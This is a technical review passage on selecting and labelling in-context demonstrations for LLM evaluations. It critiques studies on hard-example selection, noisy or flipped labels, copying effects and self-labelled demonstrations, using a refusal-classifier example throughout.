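A model may list several labels for an example that it classifies correctly. Suppose the refusal classifier lists both R and N for C, D and F, and one label for each of the others. For a test reply that also gets both labels, MarginSel would choose from C, D and F, although the model classifies C and F correctly. It would use E only for test replies for which the model lists only N.

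The examples MarginSel chooses may not even be ambiguous. On Medical Abstracts, where the task is to name the type of disease, Mistral-7B listed a single label for 82.2% of examples. For most test questions, MarginSel was therefore choosing examples for which the model had listed only one label. On Cognitive Distortion, a set of messages to therapists that show distorted thinking, however, the model listed several labels for 96.4% of examples.

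Ambati and colleagues report gains of 2 to 7 points in F1 over random choice. They tested four models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets, with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 demonstrations. Averaging their results over the models and numbers of demonstrations gives these F1 scores, in percent:

| Dataset | Random | Nearest neighbours | Hard examples only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distortion | 27.8 | 32.4 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
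| Medical Abstracts | 58.3 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| Film reviews, five labels (SST-5) | 51.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Hard examples alone beat random choice on all three datasets, but nearest neighbours beat it by a wider margin. Hard examples alone beat nearest neighbours in only 15 of 60 comparisons. The mixture beat nearest neighbours in 37.

The share of hard examples in the mixture is unclear for two of the models, because the results table gives it as 10% and the table's caption gives 90%. The nearest-neighbour scores for SST-5 are also identical for two different models, which looks like a copying error. Because the method matches examples to the test question, its gains over random choice could come from the matching instead of the difficulty.

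Ambati and colleagues explain the gains by analogy with support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. Only the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position.

Their derivation starts from attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different parts of the prompt. They simplify it to linear attention by leaving out a step called softmax, which turns similarity scores into weights that add up to 1. The output for the test question then has roughly this form:

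(W₀ + Σ yₖxₖᵀ) q

Here q is the vector for the test question, W₀ stands for what the model does without demonstrations, and xₖ and yₖ are the vectors for the input and label of demonstration k. Each demonstration adds a term to the weights, much as a training step would. Ambati and colleagues multiply each term by a coefficient βₖ, which they set to zero for every example far from the boundary, as in a support vector machine. They conclude that easy demonstrations contribute little.

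This last step assumes the conclusion. In a support vector machine, the β values come from solving an optimisation problem over the training examples, which the attention formula doesn't do. Without β, easy and hard demonstrations add the same kind of term, and the size of each one's effect depends on xₖᵀq, its similarity to the test question. If anything, the formula supports choosing nearest neighbours, and so do the results for hard examples alone.

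Ambati and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of different classes were further apart with MarginSel. On SST-5, the distance between the two extreme classes was 0.22 with MarginSel, 0.14 without demonstrations and 0.042 with random ones. But these are representations of whole prompts, including the demonstrations, and MarginSel chooses different demonstrations for different kinds of test questions. That alone could increase the distance, so the measurement is weak evidence of a better boundary between classes.

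### Showing the model its own wrong answers

An evaluator can also tell the model which demonstrations it got wrong. *Refract ICL* (Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) collects the model's zero-shot answer to every demonstration and puts it next to the gold label. The end of the prompt then repeats the demonstrations the model got wrong.

They added this to two retrieval methods on 11 datasets. With the first, a search by shared words, the additions raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score in 59 of 77 comparisons and lowered it in 7, usually by a few points at most. The original Gemini's score fell in 41 comparisons and rose in 19. Its largest loss was 27 points, on detecting sexist posts, and its gains came mostly with more demonstrations.

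Repetition seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. Removing it left Gemini 1.5 Pro's score unchanged on 6 of the 11 datasets and lowered it by 1 to 3 points on the others. Akula and colleagues do not compare repeating hard examples with repeating random ones, so even this small gain may not depend on the examples being hard.

Omidvartehrani, Daviran and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeLM*, use the model's wrong answers more selectively. Their tasks involve cleaning up tables, for example deciding whether two records describe the same product. For each test question, their method chooses two kinds of demonstrations:

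- nearby examples that include different gold labels, if there are any
- the nearest examples that the model got wrong without demonstrations, each with the model's wrong answer and then the gold label

They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 15 datasets with five demonstrations. For nearly every model and task, EdgeLM scored highest or within one standard deviation of the best method. It beat or matched random choice, label balancing and plain similarity, and both kinds of demonstrations contributed. This is better evidence for using mistakes than the earlier studies, because it covers more models and keeps the mistakes relevant to the question. But each model gets a different set of mistakes, which can complicate comparisons between models, as a later section explains.

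Researchers have also used mistakes in other ways. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) uses a vision-language model's errors to identify confusions the model is likely to repeat. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) uses incorrect examples to find additional correct ones to serve as demonstrations.

### Labelling mistakes collect among the apparent errors

All methods that look for misclassified examples rely on the gold labels. Omidvartehrani and colleagues note that their examples show where the model's prediction differs from the available label. Sometimes the prediction is right and the label is wrong.

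To see how often this happens, suppose a pool has 1,000 examples with two possible labels. The gold label is wrong for 3% of them, the model is right about 90%, and the two kinds of error are independent. The examples then divide up as follows:

| | Gold label right | Gold label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 873 | 27 |
| Model wrong | 97 | 3 |

With only two labels, the model and the gold label agree when both are wrong. They disagree on 124 examples, of which the model is wrong on 97 and the gold label is wrong on 27, or 22%. Only 3% of the whole pool is mislabelled, so an example the model appears to get wrong is about seven times as likely to be mislabelled as one picked at random.

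In general, if a is the model's accuracy and e is the share of wrong gold labels, the proportion of apparent errors that are really labelling mistakes is

ae / (ae + (1 − a)(1 − e))

It rises with the model's accuracy, because a better model makes fewer errors of its own:

| Model's accuracy | 1% of gold labels wrong | 3% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 11% | 17% |
| 90% | 8% | 22% | 32% |
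| 95% | 16% | 37% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 75% | 84% |

A method that worked on GPT-3.5 could therefore select mostly mislabelled examples when used with a much stronger model. Even if the model is 90% accurate and 3% of the pool's labels are wrong, eight random picks from the examples the model appears to get wrong would include at least one wrong label 86% of the time, compared with 22% for eight random picks from the whole pool.

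Choosing the examples with the highest misconfidence probably makes this worse, because a wrong label on an easy example raises the score just as a confident mistake by the model does. If someone had mislabelled the pancake recipe as a refusal, its misconfidence would be 0.96/0.04, or 24, and it would rank above E.

Independence is a strong assumption, since models and people often struggle with the same examples. If the model were right on only half of the 30 mislabelled examples, but still right on 90% of the whole pool, the disagreements would include 85 real errors and 15 labelling mistakes. The share of labelling mistakes would then fall to 15%. With more than two labels, the share could rise slightly, to at most 24% in the original case, because the model and the gold label can both be wrong and still disagree.

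Checking the labels takes little work, because the evaluator needs to look only at examples that might go into the prompt:

1. Take about twice as many apparent errors as the prompt needs, and mix in the same number of random examples on which the model and the gold label agree.
2. Have two people label them all without seeing the gold label or the model's answer. If they knew that every example was a suspected mistake, they might look for reasons to change its label.
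3. Compare their labels with the gold label. Correct clear slips, and work out the misconfidence again for any example whose label has changed.
4. Leave out examples on which the two people still disagree after discussing the labelling rules.

The random examples also give a rough idea of how many labels are wrong in the rest of the pool. For refusals, step 4 is likely to remove quite a few examples, since annotators often disagree about partial refusals. The next section covers how much harm a wrong label does once it is in the prompt.

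### Correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy

An example with a verified label can still make the model worse. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate correctness from utility. Let g(x) be the right answer for input x, let D be the set of demonstrations, and let R(D) be the model's error rate on the test with D in the prompt. Then demonstration i is correct if

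yᵢ = g(xᵢ)

and its utility is

R(D without i) − R(D)

A demonstration's utility is positive if removing it would increase the error rate, and negative if removing it would reduce the error rate. Correctness depends only on the demonstration, but utility also depends on the rest of the prompt and on the test questions.

Their main experiment used film reviews from SST-2 and 32 demonstrations. They edited demonstrations to change their sentiment and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" becomes negative when "can't" replaces "can". They varied the share of edited demonstrations from none to all, and averaged the results over 100 random runs.

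As a control, they replaced the demonstrations with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." If edited reviews did harm only by disrupting the prompt, neutral statements should do similar harm. They also ran the models on a test set of edited reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent for 6 of the 15 models, with all 32 demonstrations of the kind named:

| Model | Original test, original demonstrations | Original test, edited demonstrations | Original test, neutral statements | Edited test, original demonstrations | Edited test, edited demonstrations |
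|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Edited demonstrations lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 43 points, to far below its zero-shot accuracy of 96.4%, even though all their labels were correct. Neutral statements did much less damage, so disruption explains only part of the loss. The same demonstrations raised accuracy by about 41 points on the edited test, so most of the harm came from a mismatch between the demonstrations and the test.

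The largest recent models barely changed. A mismatch like this is mainly a problem for smaller models, but among older models the larger one sometimes lost more. Llama 2 70B lost 12 points, while Llama 2 13B lost 3.

Qiu and colleagues think that a prompt full of negated sentences leads the model to treat reversing the sentiment as part of the task. More simply, the model may copy the label of the demonstration that looks most like the test sentence. The edited and original sentences are nearly identical, and the harm at low replacement rates was smaller when the researchers made the two look less alike. Under either explanation, this experiment would be a worst case, since few real pools have so many near-identical sentences with opposite labels.

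The losses were smaller on logic puzzles, where the researchers added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises without changing the answers. On the hardest puzzles, replacing all eight demonstrations with these altered versions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 57.8% to 51.9% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 87.1% to 86.6%. On complex mathematics problems with irrelevant numbers added, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger Llama 2 models did not get worse.

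The position of the edited reviews also mattered, but not consistently. With 28 of 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B did worst when the edited reviews came last (58.1%), while Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they came first (85.2%). Refract ICL and EdgeLM both put the model's mistakes last, but these results give no general reason to prefer that order.

Earlier work found that a correct demonstration can help with one question and hurt on another. In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave eight hand-written GSM8K demonstrations, one at a time, to code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. For 40% of the questions, at least six of the eight led to the right answer, and for 28%, at most one did. Accuracy was about 60% with all eight together and about 83% when using only a demonstration that worked for the question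 being asked.

No selection rule is guaranteed to reach 83%, because Chen and colleagues used the correct answers to find which demonstrations worked. Each question also got eight attempts, so some successes would have been luck. They report that adding more demonstrations that worked individually lowered accuracy on easy questions, while adding ones that failed raised it on hard questions. Part of this follows from the design, because accuracy started near 99% on the easy questions and near zero on the hard ones, which left little room for it to move the other way.

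The basic observation still holds for newer models. The DiSP paper by Wang and colleagues also notes that the same demonstration can work for one question and fail for another.

Similar examples can also mislead a model. In *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection* (2023), Qin, Zhang and colleagues describe a test question about the hardest place to dust. Retrieval selected four other questions about dust as demonstrations. The answer to the last one was "most buildings", which was also an option in the test question, and GPT-3.5 wrongly chose it. With random demonstrations, it correctly chose the attic. For reasoning tasks with many demonstrations, Chung and colleagues found that the most similar examples did worse than both the least similar ones and an unselected set, probably because problems that look alike can need different methods.

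### When a few hard cases are worth including

Qiu and colleagues' results also show that including a few hard cases can be worthwhile. When they edited 8 of the 32 demonstrations, no model lost more than 1.5 points on the original test, and 13 of the 15 models improved on the edited test. Llama 3.1 8B lost half a point on the original reviews and gained 15 on the edited ones. The two models that got worse on the edited test were the smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, so a very small model may not be able to use such examples.

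Whether this is a good trade depends on how many test questions resemble the hard cases. If a share q of the test does, and the hard demonstrations gain G points on those questions and lose L points on the rest, they raise the overall score when

q > L / (G + L)

With eight edited demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B does better overall only if q, the share of test questions similar to the hard cases, is above about 3%. With all 32 edited, it gains 23 points on those questions but loses 33 on the rest, so q has to be above 59%. A few hard cases can therefore help even if similar questions are fairly rare, but a prompt full of them helps only if such questions make up most of the test.

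The best candidates are cases that clarify an ambiguity in the instructions and are common in the test. For the refusal classifier, item D would qualify if chatbots often apologise and then comply. The evaluator could start with random demonstrations that include both labels, replace up to a quarter of them with audited cases like D, and compare the two prompts on a validation set. If the model is strong and the scores hardly differ, the random set is better because it takes less work and is easier for others to reproduce.

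Item E's gold label depends on the labelling convention, and some annotators might call a history of locks a poor answer instead of a refusal. If they disagree, the evaluator should write the convention into the instructions before using E as a demonstration, since one example cannot show the model whether the rule covers answers about locks, evasive answers or all unhelpful answers.

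## How much do wrong labels in the demonstrations matter?

A few wrong labels scattered at random through a classification prompt usually lower accuracy by a point or two, and sometimes have no measurable effect. They reduce accuracy more when they all fall on one class, when they follow a pattern in the inputs, or when a mislabelled demonstration closely resembles the test question. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, many of them old.

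### A dispute from 2022

Min and colleagues started the dispute by giving each demonstration a label drawn at random from the task's label set. They tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring the answers, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

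Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that these averages hid large differences between tasks. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with gold ones. They proposed two measures of how much the labels matter. The first is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × s

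Across 17 classification datasets, the slope of accuracy against the percentage of correctly labeled demonstrations was about 0.31, so each extra percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. On individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

The second measure is the share of the demonstrations' benefit that depends on correct labels:

(gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot)

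Suppose the refusal classifier is 80% accurate with gold labels, 72% with random labels and 60% with no demonstrations. Random labels then remove (80 − 72) / (80 − 60), or 40%, of the demonstrations' benefit.

The slope is more useful to an evaluator whose pool has a few wrong labels. With two labels, random labels are wrong about half the time, so the classifier loses 8 points when half its labels are wrong. If the loss is linear, the slope is 0.16 points per percentage point of wrong labels, and a pool with 5% wrong labels would lower the score by 0.8 points. The ratio can also mislead when demonstrations barely help. Scores of 90, 89.5 and 89 give a ratio of 0.5, although random labels lower the score by only half a point.

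### How both results can hold

Random labels disrupt only the input-label mapping. The demonstrations still convey the format, the label space and the distribution of inputs, and the refusal classifier may need little more than these if it can already recognise most refusals. About half of its random labels would also be right.

The two studies also used different methods. One of Min and colleagues' scoring methods, the channel method, uses the probability of the input given each label, instead of the probability of each label given the input. Yoo and colleagues found that this method and a more detailed task description in the prompt each made models less sensitive to wrong labels. More demonstrations raised both accuracy and sensitivity to wrong labels.

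Low sensitivity can also mean that the model cannot do the task. In Yoo and colleagues' results, the tasks with slopes below 0.1 were those on which the model struggled even with gold labels. Averaging such tasks with easier ones makes labels look less important than they are on tasks the model can learn.

Some of the largest slopes partly reflect the balance of labels. If most posts in a dataset are harmless, flipping every label turns a prompt with mostly "not hate" labels into one with mostly "hate" labels. To control for this, Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on lopsided datasets using balanced demonstrations. The average slope was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J, so balance explains only part of the effect.

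### Models that follow a wrong rule

Models also differ in how readily they adopt a rule that contradicts the usual meaning of the labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with 16 demonstrations per class and flipped the labels, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They did not flip the test labels, so a model that scored 90% with correct demonstrations would score 10% if it followed the flipped rule perfectly.

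OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the original GPT-3 models did not fall below chance. Google's largest PaLM model fell to 31%, but the versions trained to follow instructions did not fall below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at overriding a label's usual meaning, and that instruction training makes them less likely to do so. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that training on arbitrary symbols instead of meaningful labels restored the ability to override usual meanings.

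A model that can learn an unfamiliar rule from demonstrations can therefore also learn a mistaken one. But if it picks up the rule that most demonstrations follow, it could be unaffected by random errors in 5% of the labels and still adopt a reversed rule when every label is flipped.

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how such errors arise inside older open models. Its main prompts swapped the labels consistently, so every demonstration from one class had the same wrong label. With 40 such demonstrations, GPT-J lost an average of 28 points across 14 datasets. It lost 15 points with random labels and 12 when half the labels were correct.

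On tasks with more than two labels, a confused model would spread its errors over all the wrong labels, while an imitating model would favor the wrong label that the demonstrations assigned to the class. GPT-J increasingly chose that label, about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as at the start.

They also read predictions from the model's intermediate layers. Accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect demonstrations in the early layers and diverged only in later ones. Switching off GPT-J's later layers raised its accuracy with swapped labels from 37% to 48%, compared with 66% for the full model with correct labels. Much of the drop in accuracy came from attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the prompt. Some late heads copy the labels of earlier demonstrations from the same class. Removing five such heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct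 and incorrect demonstrations by 39% on average, with almost no loss when the labels were correct.

### Tests on newer models

These experiments are history in the sense that few evaluators still use the models. Later tests show that wrong labels can still matter, though they mostly use small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in its instruction-tuned version, with no demonstrations and with eight:

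| Task | None | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of eight tasks | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

Flipping the label on one demonstration lowered scores on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and flipping eight lowered them by more than 40. On the duplicate-question task, the model still did far better with flipped labels than with none, which is similar to Min and colleagues' results.

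Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn reversed label meanings from a few demonstrations. The sentiment results fit a slightly weaker conclusion, that the model follows the flipped rule about half the time. Eight demonstrations may be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to take on a persona.

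The task matters as well. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model, including those with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that demonstrations alone worked very badly with flipped labels on a task of judging whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Model size therefore predicts whether a model can learn flipped labels less cleanly than the 2023 results suggested.

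A demonstration with worked reasoning can have errors in the reasoning or in the final answer. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested each kind of error separately on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Neither kind made much difference with four or five demonstrations, but with 40, either kind roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on a set of questions about dates.

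A third task asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips. Wrong answers in the demonstrations led the models to reverse their own answers, but wrong reasoning with the right answer did little harm. When the only options are "yes" and "no", a model can learn to swap them, whereas random wrong numbers in mathematics problems follow no rule that it could learn and apply elsewhere. Adding demonstrations therefore does little to protect against wrong labels if the errors are all of the same kind.

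The largest model in these experiments is much smaller than the strongest current models. Qiu and colleagues found that correctly labelled but unhelpful demonstrations were especially harmful to smaller models. This is mildly encouraging for stronger models, but they did not test wrong labels. Wrong labels could still affect strong models when the right label depends on a convention, as with partial refusals, because the model may then rely more on the demonstrations than on its prior guess.

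### The same error rate can do different harm

Two sets of labels can have the same error rate but different kinds of errors. Errors can be random, as when an annotator occasionally clicks the wrong label. They can be confined to one class, as when annotators miss some refusals but never mark a compliant reply as a refusal. Or they can follow a pattern in the input, as when annotators mark every reply that begins with an apology as a refusal.

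To see why this matters, take a pool of 1,000 chatbot replies, half of them refusals, with 100 wrong labels. Suppose a model simply copies the majority label of the five demonstrations most similar to the test question, that these five really belong to the same class and type as the question, and that the test has the same mix of replies as the pool. The errors then have these effects:

| Kind of error | Wrong labels in the pool | Test questions the model gets wrong |
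|---|---|---|
| Random | Any 100 replies | 0.9%, spread evenly |
| One class | 100 of the 500 refusals | 2.9%, all of them refusals |
| Pattern | All 100 replies that apologise and then comply | 10%, all of them replies of this type |

With random errors, the model errs only if at least three of the five similar demonstrations are wrong, which is rare when each has a 10% chance of being wrong. When the errors fall only on refusals, each refusal demonstration has a 20% chance of being wrong. When the errors follow a pattern, all five similar demonstrations are wrong, and correct labels elsewhere don't prevent the model's error. If the model copied only the most similar demonstration, it would be wrong 10% of the time with all three kinds of error. Real models also use what the labels mean, so they would often not copy the wrong ones.

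Patterned errors are also the hardest to notice. If the same annotators labelled the demonstrations and the test set, both probably contain the same mistakes, and a model that learns the mistaken rule will score higher for it. A model that labels its own demonstrations is likely to make patterned errors too, as the next section explains.

The evidence on language models is less clear than this example. In Halawi and colleagues' experiments, consistently swapping the labels did about twice as much harm as assigning them at random, but swapping made every label wrong, while random labels are sometimes right. A fair comparison would use the same error rate for both.

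*Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of noise, using small networks trained to fit linear relationships between numbers. These networks tolerated uniformly distributed noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.10, but normally distributed noise only up to 0.45. The form of the noise can therefore matter as well as its size, although this result provides little evidence about errors in labelling text.

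Errors confined to one class do the most harm when they remove a label from the prompt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models eight demonstrations of a task with four labels (dog, cat, bird and fish) and tested them on descriptions of one animal. Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored 78% to 92% with balanced, correct labels and 45% to 73% with random labels. They scored 0% when all eight demonstrations had the same label and it named an animal other than the one being tested.

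Liu counted only questions whose answer was missing from the prompt, so the zero is less dramatic than it looks. With only "cat" labels in the prompt, a model would do very well on cats. Still, the models treated the labels in the prompt almost as a complete list of the possible answers. In a version with two labels, Qwen3-8B's base model got 42% of the dog questions right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were. In one test, a single correct counterexample restored accuracy to 100% when it came last in the prompt, but had no effect when it came first.

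Liu did not study labelling mistakes, but they could also produce single-label prompts. If an annotator misses the only two refusals in a prompt of 16 replies, the error rate is 12.5%, but no reply is labelled R. The instruction would still mention R, and chat models may cope better. An instruction-tuned Llama model in its usual chat format lost only 18 points with single-label prompts, but another chat model behaved unpredictably. Counting the labels in each prompt is an easy precaution.

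### Noisy labels in classification, and a remedy

Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied random errors in a pool from which a retriever picks ten similar demonstrations for each question. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the labels with other labels chosen at random. On detecting hate speech in tweets, Llama 2 7B's accuracy changed as follows:

| Wrong labels in the pool | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
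|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.4 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 55.8 |

Between the lowest and highest error rates, the slope is 0.31, the same as Yoo and colleagues' average. But raising the error rate from 0% to 10% lowered performance by only 1.7 points, and the steepest drop came between 30% and 40%. A slope fitted over the whole range would therefore overstate the harm at the error rates a reasonably careful evaluator would face.

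They trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to correct the labels. It reads all ten demonstrations together, so it can use the others to check each label, and then writes out a corrected list. The corrections raised Llama 2's accuracy, averaged over the error rates, from 63.7% to 70.2% on the tweets and from 72.0% to 77.2% on paraphrases. Scores also varied less between runs.

The training requires a subset with reliable labels, which Kang and colleagues set at 10% of the training data, or 900 examples for the tweets. An evaluator who has those could draw the demonstrations from them alone, though retrieval would have fewer close matches to choose from. The method makes more sense when the clean examples cover too little of the task.

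On film reviews with five ratings, between 50% and 90% of the labels were right before correction, depending on the error rate, and 62% to 67% were right afterwards. Average label accuracy fell from 70% to 65%, yet Llama 2's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 49.5%. The correcting model probably tended to confuse neighbouring ratings, such as "good" and "great", while a random error can turn "terrible" into "great". If so, this is another case in which the kind of error matters more than the rate.

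### Wrong answers in text generation

When the model has to write an answer, it has no short list of labels to choose from. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tested Llama 2 7B on six tasks covering factual questions, reading comprehension and code. They put two kinds of wrong answer in the demonstrations: plausible errors, which were false but related answers written by GPT-4, and unrelated errors, which were answers from a different task.

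Their remedy, local perplexity ranking, needs no clean subset. An answer that does not fit its question tends to raise the text's perplexity. A difficult question with a correct answer can be surprising too, so the method compares each demonstration only with similar ones:

1. Choose the demonstrations by any rule, such as nearest-neighbour retrieval.
2. For each one, find its four nearest neighbours in the pool.
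3. Rank the five examples by the perplexity of question and answer together.
4. If the chosen demonstration is in the more surprising half, replace it with its nearest neighbour from the less surprising half.

Averaging Gao and colleagues' results over the six tasks gives these scores, from 0 to 100:

| Wrong answers in the pool | Random choice | Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours with remedy |
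|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| 20%, plausible | 33.7 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| 60%, plausible | 27.3 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| 20%, unrelated | 30.6 | 33.8 | 40.1 |
| 60%, unrelated | 14.4 | 15.4 | 26.9 |

The unrelated answers lowered scores much more, but they are unlike ordinary labelling mistakes. A database query given as the answer to a science question breaks the format as well as the link between question and answer. The plausible errors are closer to what careless annotators or a model would produce, and when 20% of the answers were wrong in this way, scores fell by 2 to 3 points. With a noisy pool, eight demonstrations were generally no better than two.

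The remedy barely lowers performance when the pool is clean and recovers much of the loss when it is not. But it depends on most nearby answers being right. When 90% of the answers were unrelated to their questions, its gain with nearest neighbours shrank to less than a point. It also needs a model that can tell a fitting answer from a poor one, and it helped very little with the smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

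A filter based on surprise also makes it harder for an evaluator to include hard cases, because the model can give a low probability to a correct label as well as a wrong one. In the pool of six replies, the model gives a probability of only 0.08 to R, the correct label for the history of locks, so the filter would tend to remove that example. Selecting hard examples has the opposite fault, since it gathers wrong labels, as the previous section showed. Someone has to read each example to tell whether a surprising label is correct.

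### Why a similar demonstration makes a wrong label costlier

A wrong label matters most when its input is close to the test question. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) calls this the copying effect. Random labels did almost as well as gold ones when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but much worse when the demonstrations were the nearest neighbours of each test question.

One experiment measured how often models copy labels from the demonstrations by including the test question itself among them, with either the right or the wrong label. The task was to classify product reviews as positive or negative. GPT-J repeated the right label 90.8% of the time and the wrong label 73.9% of the time. The larger GPT-NeoX repeated the wrong label 81.7% of the time.

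For GPT-J, one wrong label therefore cut accuracy on that question from 90.8% to 26.1%, a loss of about 65 points. If every question had a near-duplicate in its prompt and 5% of those near-duplicates had wrong labels, average accuracy would fall by 3.2 points. At Yoo and colleagues' average slope, the same error rate would lower accuracy by 1.5 points. Near-duplicates are rarer than this in most pools, but retrieval is designed to find them. The copying heads that Halawi and colleagues describe may explain the loss, since they pass on the labels of demonstrations that resemble the question.

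Gao and colleagues' results on GeoQuery, the database task where retrieval helped so much, show that wrong labels can cancel this benefit. With a clean pool, nearest neighbours scored 44.2 and random demonstrations 28.0. The lead shrank to 4 points when 20% of the pool had unrelated answers, and disappeared at 40%. At 60%, nearest neighbours scored 10.0 and random demonstrations 14.1. When the wrong answers were plausible, retrieval stayed ahead even at 60% (34.9 against 26.3). In two classification tasks, wrong labels barely affected random selection but clearly hurt retrieval.

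Lyu and colleagues reduced the copying in two ways. They replaced each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the source text, which is usually on the same subject but less similar. They also used synonyms as labels, marking demonstrations "good" or "bad" when the model had to answer "great" or "terrible". The demonstrations came from unlabelled text and were given random labels. Across six datasets, GPT-J averaged 58.5% with the retrieved sentences, below the 61.0% it reached with no demonstrations. The two changes raised its average to 65.8%, close to the 67.9% it reached with gold-labelled examples. An evaluator whose labels are mostly correct has less reason to make these changes, because reducing the copying also reduces the benefit of correct labels.

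Reasoning models can copy a demonstration's reasoning as well as its label. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes models that copied intermediate steps, and even the final conclusion, from a demonstration whose wording overlapped with the question. This can cause an error even when the demonstration is correct, but flawed solutions to similar problems are an obvious thing to avoid.

Labels take more work to check with retrieval than with a fixed prompt. If the prompt has eight fixed demonstrations, an evaluator can have two people read all eight. With retrieval, any wrong label in the pool could be retrieved for the question it would harm most. The evaluator can run the retriever before the model, list the demonstrations it picks, and check those that appear most often or are closest to a test question. To estimate roughly how much the remaining random errors could lower the score, the evaluator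 can flip a tenth of the labels on purpose and rerun the validation set.

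## What happens when the model under test labels its own demonstrations?

Self-supplied labels can show a model the format of a task and make its answers more consistent, but they cannot correct the model's confident errors. When the model already knows the concept behind the labels, well-chosen self-supplied labels have worked about as well as gold ones. They can fail completely when the correct labels follow a convention only the evaluator knows, or when some other feature of the text stands out more to the model. Much of the evidence comes from Llama 3.1 models with at most 70 billion parameters.

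### Six replies with the model's own labels

Suppose an evaluator has the pool of six replies but no gold labels. The refusal classifier labels them with a zero-shot prompt, and the evaluator uses the labeled replies as demonstrations. The classifier mislabels two of them, giving R to D, the apology followed by full instructions, and N to E, the history of locks.

With gold labels, D and E helped to show that a reply should be judged by whether the chatbot complied, not by whether it sounded like a refusal, but with the model's own labels they show the opposite. The prompt now contains a reply that apologises and then complies but is labelled R, so the model may be more likely to mislabel a similar test reply than it would be with a zero-shot prompt.

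The model produced these labels from the text and its own weights, so they contain no new information about the replies. But the prompt doesn't show where a label came from, so the model can become more confident in a mistaken rule without new evidence.

Demonstrations that a model labels itself still convey everything except the input-label mapping, and sometimes that is enough for the model to do the task. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored about 89.5% on the film reviews of SST-2 whether the demonstrations had the model's own labels, correct labels or random ones. On a second dataset, CR, it scored about 74.2% in all three cases. Since random labels did just as well, these results show that label correctness hardly mattered on these tasks, and they provide little evidence about the quality of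 the model's labels.

### Hard examples drop out of sight

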